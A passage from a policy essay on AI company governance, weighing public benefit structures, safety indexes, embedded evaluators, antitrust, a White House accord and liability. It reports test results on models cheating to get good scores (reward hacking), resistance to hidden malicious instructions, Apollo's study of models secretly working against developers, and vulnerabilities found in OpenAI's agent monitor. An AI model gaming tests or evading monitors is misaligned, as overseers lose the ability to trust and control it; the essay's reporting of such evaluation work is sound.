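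A bigger problem is that the index rewards disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and when a company publishes little, the experts have less evidence for giving it credit on the other indicators. xAI, for example, did not answer the questionnaire. ESG ratings, on which the Business Roundtable's signatories did well, also reward disclosure.

The index came out before the pauses of August to November, so we can check it against what the companies did next. Its top two companies announced most of the pauses, as we might expect. But Meta, in fourth place, announced a safety delay, and Google, in third, apparently did not. The index and the table of decisions share a bias, since neither counts safety delays that companies don't announce.

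The experts' other main conclusion was that no company was adequately prepared for existential threats, including the loss of human control over AI. Little in the table contradicts this. The companies stopped particular kinds of work for weeks at a time, and none announced that it had solved the problem before resuming.

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these difficulties. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing comparisons of models, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One test measured how often a model cheated to get a good score instead of doing its task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions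 hidden in a document, with Anthropic's close behind.

The two PBCs' strong cheating results may not come from their legal structure, because customers will pay for a model that does the task honestly, which gives every company a profit motive to improve. The Google model in that test also came from its Flash line, not its newest Gemini 4 generation. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, chairs the safety committee at OpenAI, whose model ranked first. Gray Swan says it funds these evaluations independently and controls the findings.

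### Why structure is hard to isolate

There are too few companies for a reliable comparison. If legal structure had no effect and we ranked these five companies by how responsibly they behaved, the two PBCs would still take the top two places one time in ten by luck. Including all nine companies in the index would reduce that to about one in 36, but three of the other four are Chinese and the fourth is French, so they work under different laws and in different markets.

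The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic chose unusual structures because they were worried about AI. People with those worries would probably have hired more safety researchers and published more about risks even at an ordinary company. To separate the founders' influence from the structure's, we would want to compare these companies with a lab that had no special structure but whose founders had similar worries.

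DeepMind's founders wanted independence from Google and did not get it, yet Google DeepMind scored only slightly below OpenAI in the safety index, and its average grade was nearly twice Meta's. This suggests that the people who run a lab matter a good deal, perhaps more than its legal form. But this is only one case, and Google has an older and more valuable reputation to protect than OpenAI does.

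Employees also influence companies, regardless of their charters. An Axios column, republished in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), says that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned that staff with valuable shares would push the other way. If employees helped bring about the pauses, the companies' hiring may have contributed more to them than their boards did. The same column reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for limits or regulation at the end of November, so these calls don't distinguish the PBCs from the others either.

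The government also puts pressure on every developer. It blocked foreigners' access to Mythos from 12 to 30 June. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the White House had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It also says a proposed licensing law would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to releases. A company has less to lose by stopping a dangerous launch if it expects officials to stop it anyway.

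Finally, the companies affect one another. Amodei says he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this usually has good effects, but points out that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Anthropic's structure could be doing a lot of good while the differences between the companies shrink, if rivals copy its precautions. But if rivals cut precautions to keep up, Anthropic will look better by comparison even though the race has become more dangerous.

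## What would make a public purpose binding in a race?

Suppose a new safety test takes two months. If only one developer has to pass it, that developer releases its model two months late and may lose customers to its rivals. If every developer has to pass it, they are all delayed equally. A rule for one company is easier to get, because the company can agree to it, but the company is more likely to weaken or abandon the rule when it becomes expensive.

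The main proposals differ in how many companies they would bind:

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who could enforce it | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider rights to sue over the mission | Public benefit corporations (PBCs) | Whoever gets the right to sue | Legal bills, slower decisions |
| Supervision by an attorney general | One company | The state, in court | Reporting, delays to big transactions |
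| Audits of the mission | One company, unless a law requires them | The board | Fees, embarrassing findings |
| Pay tied to safety | One company | The board | Bonuses |
| Evaluators inside the company | One company | The parties to the contract | Staff time, possible leaks |
| An agreement to slow down | Companies that sign | The other signatories, if it is legal | Lost time, antitrust suits |
| Mandatory safety audits | Every developer the law covers | A regulator | Fees, delays after a bad result |
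| Licences | Every developer that needs one | A regulator, by withdrawing the licence | Less freedom to release models |
| Liability or a tax on harm | Every developer | Courts or the tax authority | The harm caused, up to what the company can pay |

### Lawsuits and supervision

Only large shareholders can now sue a Delaware PBC over its mission. Legislators could extend that right to the state's attorney general, or to people whom the company harms. This would achieve little by itself, because the safe harbor would still protect any board that was informed and had no conflict of interest. A more useful reform would make the safe harbor depend on a written record of how the directors weighed the public benefit. The record would cost almost nothing to keep, and a judge could at least check that the directors had weighed the benefit.

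A stricter law might also lead companies to give up PBC status, since their shareholders can vote to convert them into ordinary corporations. Any rule that burdens only PBCs has this weakness.

Securities law is harder to escape because investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can take a listed company to court for misleading statements. Lévesque counts listed companies' stricter legal duties among the tools campaigners could use. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose extending a 2023 rule that requires companies to report serious cyber incidents within four days. The extended rule would also cover AI incidents and require companies to describe their AI governance every year.

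Disclosure rules would help outsiders learn what happened, but securities law mainly punishes false statements, not harmful conduct. A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The rules also focus on what matters to investors, so they may leave out harm that doesn't affect the share price.

Lévesque's other lever, shareholder activism, looks weak at Anthropic. Shareholders could propose, for example, that the company publish its trustees' advice, but the founders control 50.1% of the general votes and could defeat the proposal.

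State attorneys general have had more influence. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI before its restructuring. But they had this influence because a charity controlled OpenAI and the company needed them not to object. Anthropic has no controlling charity, so a state would probably need a new law to supervise its mission in the same way.

### Targets, audits and bonuses

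Christopher Marquis, a management professor at Cambridge, wants state law to require public benefit corporations to define their missions more specifically. In his Basis Point Insight article, he proposes measurable goals with deadlines, written into a company's governing documents and tied to bonuses and promotion. Independent experts would audit a detailed public report each year, and a chief ethics officer could halt a product.

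Outside audits seem worth having, because the board of a public benefit corporation now chooses its own standards and judges whether the company has met them. An auditor could check whether the company ran the tests it promised, or gave safety researchers the promised computing power. Auditors would find it much harder to judge whether the company had benefited humanity.

Bonuses are a weaker tool. Suppose an executive owns $200 million of shares and a rushed launch would raise the share price by 5%. She would gain $10 million, so the threat of losing a $1 million safety bonus wouldn't deter her. Safety bonuses may still influence middle managers, but a bonus for having few incidents would reward people who don't look for them.

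### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators might notice what auditors miss in an annual report. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluation as the first of three steps, followed by coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he wanted evaluators to have ongoing access, much like an employee's, to a company's internal systems, training and safety practices. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the first step.

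By 15 October, Anthropic had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters sets out the terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

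OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report any refusal to confirm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

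Access matters because tests can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, but a company that gives the model a million tasks a day would have about 100 dangerous incidents in that day. An evaluator who can read the company's internal records has a much better chance of finding them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings.

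Small teams have already found problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, after spending three weeks attacking it.

The evaluators' independence is less secure. The companies choose them and can influence what they publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

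Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said publicly that they thought it was over how they had communicated with such evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell METR or Apollo.

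Evaluators can't stop a release, but they could report directly to people with more power. At OpenAI that would be the Foundation's safety committee, and at Anthropic the trustees. This would be a small burden on the companies and would make it harder for managers to keep bad news from the people responsible for protecting the mission.

### Agreements to slow down

Amodei's second step would bind several companies at once. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. But a letter or an essay doesn't commit any rival to slowing down, and a contract that did so might be illegal.

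America's main antitrust law, the Sherman Act, restricts agreements between competitors to reduce output, which companies usually make in order to raise prices. A joint slowdown in AI could look like such an agreement, whatever its motive. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the labs put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about developing common safety procedures, with slower releases as a consequence.

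If three labs promise not to train a larger model before July, they restrict output directly. They could instead develop a test for dangerous hacking and each promise not to release a model that fails it, leaving them free to release any model that passes at any time. The second agreement would be easier to defend and would do more to reward safety.

Lawyers disagree about how much protection companies need from antitrust law. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law already protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of antitrust action may deter labs from useful joint testing and information sharing. In 2014 the authorities issued a statement reassuring companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats.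 Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that statement as a model for AI safety, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety and said OpenAI had already been discussing it with Anthropic and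 Google for several weeks.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss safety can also agree to do as little as possible. Carmakers that had worked together on technology to reduce emissions then agreed not to clean exhaust gases any better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. A waiver should therefore let AI companies agree on minimum precautions but never on maximum ones.

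An informal slowdown might avoid some legal trouble, but nobody could enforce it. Courts generally won't enforce an illegal agreement either, so a company that kept its promise would have no legal remedy against one that broke it. As of early December 2026, the leading AI developers do not seem to have announced any binding agreement on pace, though Anthropic delayed its own training without one.

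### The White House accord

The closest thing to a common rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and give oversight to an independent committee of its board.

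The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty. Business Standard points out that it also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Two companies could both keep their promises even if one hired a strict auditor and the other a lenient one.

The administration later agreed on dates with the companies, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. OpenAI presents its four evaluation agreements as part of keeping these promises.

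The accord has an advantage over the charters of OpenAI and Anthropic because it also covers Google, Meta and SpaceX. But it doesn't cover Chinese developers, and any signatory can withdraw. It might work best as a draft law, since the companies would find it awkward to claim they couldn't do what they had already promised.

### Rules for every developer

Illinois has made audits compulsory through SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, before the accord existed. Under a mandatory audit, a developer can't drop the auditor over inconvenient findings, and a careful company no longer puts itself at a disadvantage by accepting scrutiny that its rivals avoid. The value of the audit still depends on what the auditor can see and what happens after a bad result.

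State laws are also vulnerable. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, create no new regulator and shield developers from liability. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, calls this a power grab. She also describes how Colorado had just removed its AI Act's duty of care, ban on algorithmic discrimination and requirement to assess a system's impact, after lobbying by what she says were more than 150 industry representatives.

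Several proposals would apply nationally. Amodei called in June for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The draft law that Anthropic circulated privately would have given the government a much narrower power. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. It could hire experts quickly, but the companies it regulated might have too much influence over it.

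*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for Congress to create a new expert agency instead. It criticizes the government's habit of improvising with laws written for other purposes. The June block on Mythos, for example, relied on export controls and ended after informal negotiations. The government can act fast this way, but rivals can't plan around a rule that officials negotiate privately with one company.

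A licence could also make a public purpose binding. The British Academy's principles expect directors to owe especially high duties to the public when their companies perform important public functions, as water companies and banks do. A regulator could license only AI developers whose charters put safety ahead of returns in decisions such as whether to release a model. OpenAI's charter already does this, while Anthropic, Google and Meta would have to change theirs. The regulator could withdraw the licence if a board ignored the rule, so enforcement would no longer depend on directors suing themselves.

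The cost would fall most heavily on small companies. A $20 million audit would take 0.03% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its recent rate, but 20% of the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the largest companies of trying to shape the rules in their favour. A law could address much of this concern by covering only the most powerful models, since small companies that don't build them wouldn't need an audit.

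### Charging for harm and sharing windfalls

Liability applies to every developer and doesn't require regulators to choose the precautions. It comes close to Mayer's idea of charging harm against profit, except that a court imposes the charge.

Liability works badly for disasters larger than the company. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion could cause $20 trillion of damage, and could make this 0.1 percentage points less likely by spending $10 billion. The precaution would be worth taking because it would save the public $20 billion on average. But the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss would fall by just $1.5 billion, and it would not spend the $10 billion. A tax of $20 billion for each 0.1 percentage points of risk would change its decision, provided somebody could measure the risk.

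Liability can also be slow. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle claims by 47 states and other jurisdictions that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said that fines and lawsuits come after the harm and cannot replace rules. A large settlement may still make other companies more careful about common and provable injuries, but it would come too late for a catastrophe.

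In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford suggested a "windfall clause", a promise by an AI company to give away a share of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, and a company promises 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of world output, or $1.2 trillion. It would owe nothing on a profit of $1 trillion, and $160 billion on a profit of $2 trillion.

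A promise to share very large future profits would cost a company almost nothing today, so it should be easy to sign. It might also make the race slightly less intense, because losing to a rival matters less if the winner has to share. But it would not make models safer, and a company rich enough to owe the money might be able to escape the contract. No leading AI company seems to have adopted such a clause. OpenAI had a similar cap on investors' returns, but removed it once investors had reason to think it might limit what they earned.

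### Taking AI away from profit-seeking companies

Some critics think these measures do not solve the main problem. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developed in an economy that depends on growth will probably pursue growth in ways that harm people. They would have people govern AI together as a commons, limit the resources it uses, and favour tools over systems that act on their own.

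Removing shareholders would remove one reason to hurry, but governments have others, including military rivalry. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear plant, so no investor was pressing for a return when the reactor exploded in 1986. A public AI lab would need independent safety inspectors just as a private one does.

Partial public ownership is a more modest idea. Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders have each proposed giving Americans a financial stake in AI companies. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls government stakes in these companies fundamentally unworkable. Such stakes would also give the government a reason to regulate the companies less strictly. If the government owned 10% of a developer, a safety rule that cut the company's value by $100 billion would cost the Treasury $10 billion.

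B Cavello of the Aspen Institute prefers "public AI", meaning open models that communities can use and adapt like public infrastructure. Cavello told Mother Jones that partial ownership is not the best place to focus (*What AI regulation and ownership could be*, 2026). Open models would reduce the power of a few companies, but nobody can recall one after release, so this approach suits ordinary models better than very dangerous ones.

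Nonprofit ownership makes it harder to raise money. OpenAI tried it and concluded that it couldn't pay for its research without investors. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025) connects this with tax law, which doesn't let a charity distribute its profits to private owners. This is only one case, and OpenAI's managers and staff stood to gain from bringing in investors. But the amount of money needed has grown so much since then that donations look even less adequate. Only governments could readily replace the private money, and they have shown little sign of wanting to.

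### Does talk of purpose delay regulation?

Marquis thinks AI companies have used PBC status as "ethics-washing", because it makes them look accountable and so helps them avoid stricter oversight. Bebchuk and Tallarita made the same general objection to stakeholder promises. If they are right, adopting a weak purpose could be worse for the public than adopting none.

Mayer replies that regulation works badly when companies resist its aims. Colorado's experience supports him, since the industry weakened the law before the law could do much. But it also suggests a problem with his remedy, because companies that resist regulation won't sincerely adopt a purpose that makes them welcome it.

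It is hard to show that corporate purpose has delayed regulation much. The White House opposed a new regulator in March 2026 for reasons that had little to do with any company's charter, and Google and Meta, which are not PBCs, signed the September accord. The accord is better evidence for the critics, because officials offered voluntary promises when many people were asking for laws. But we don't know that Congress would have acted without it.

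A company's lobbying is probably the best evidence of whether its purpose helps or hinders regulation. A company that believes its rivals are forcing it to take risks should want rules that bind every competitor, including itself. Its charter could require it to publish every draft law it circulates and every change it asks legislators to make, and its mission guardians could review them. This would not slow the company down in the race, and it would show fairly quickly whether the company was asking for limits in public while weakening them in private.
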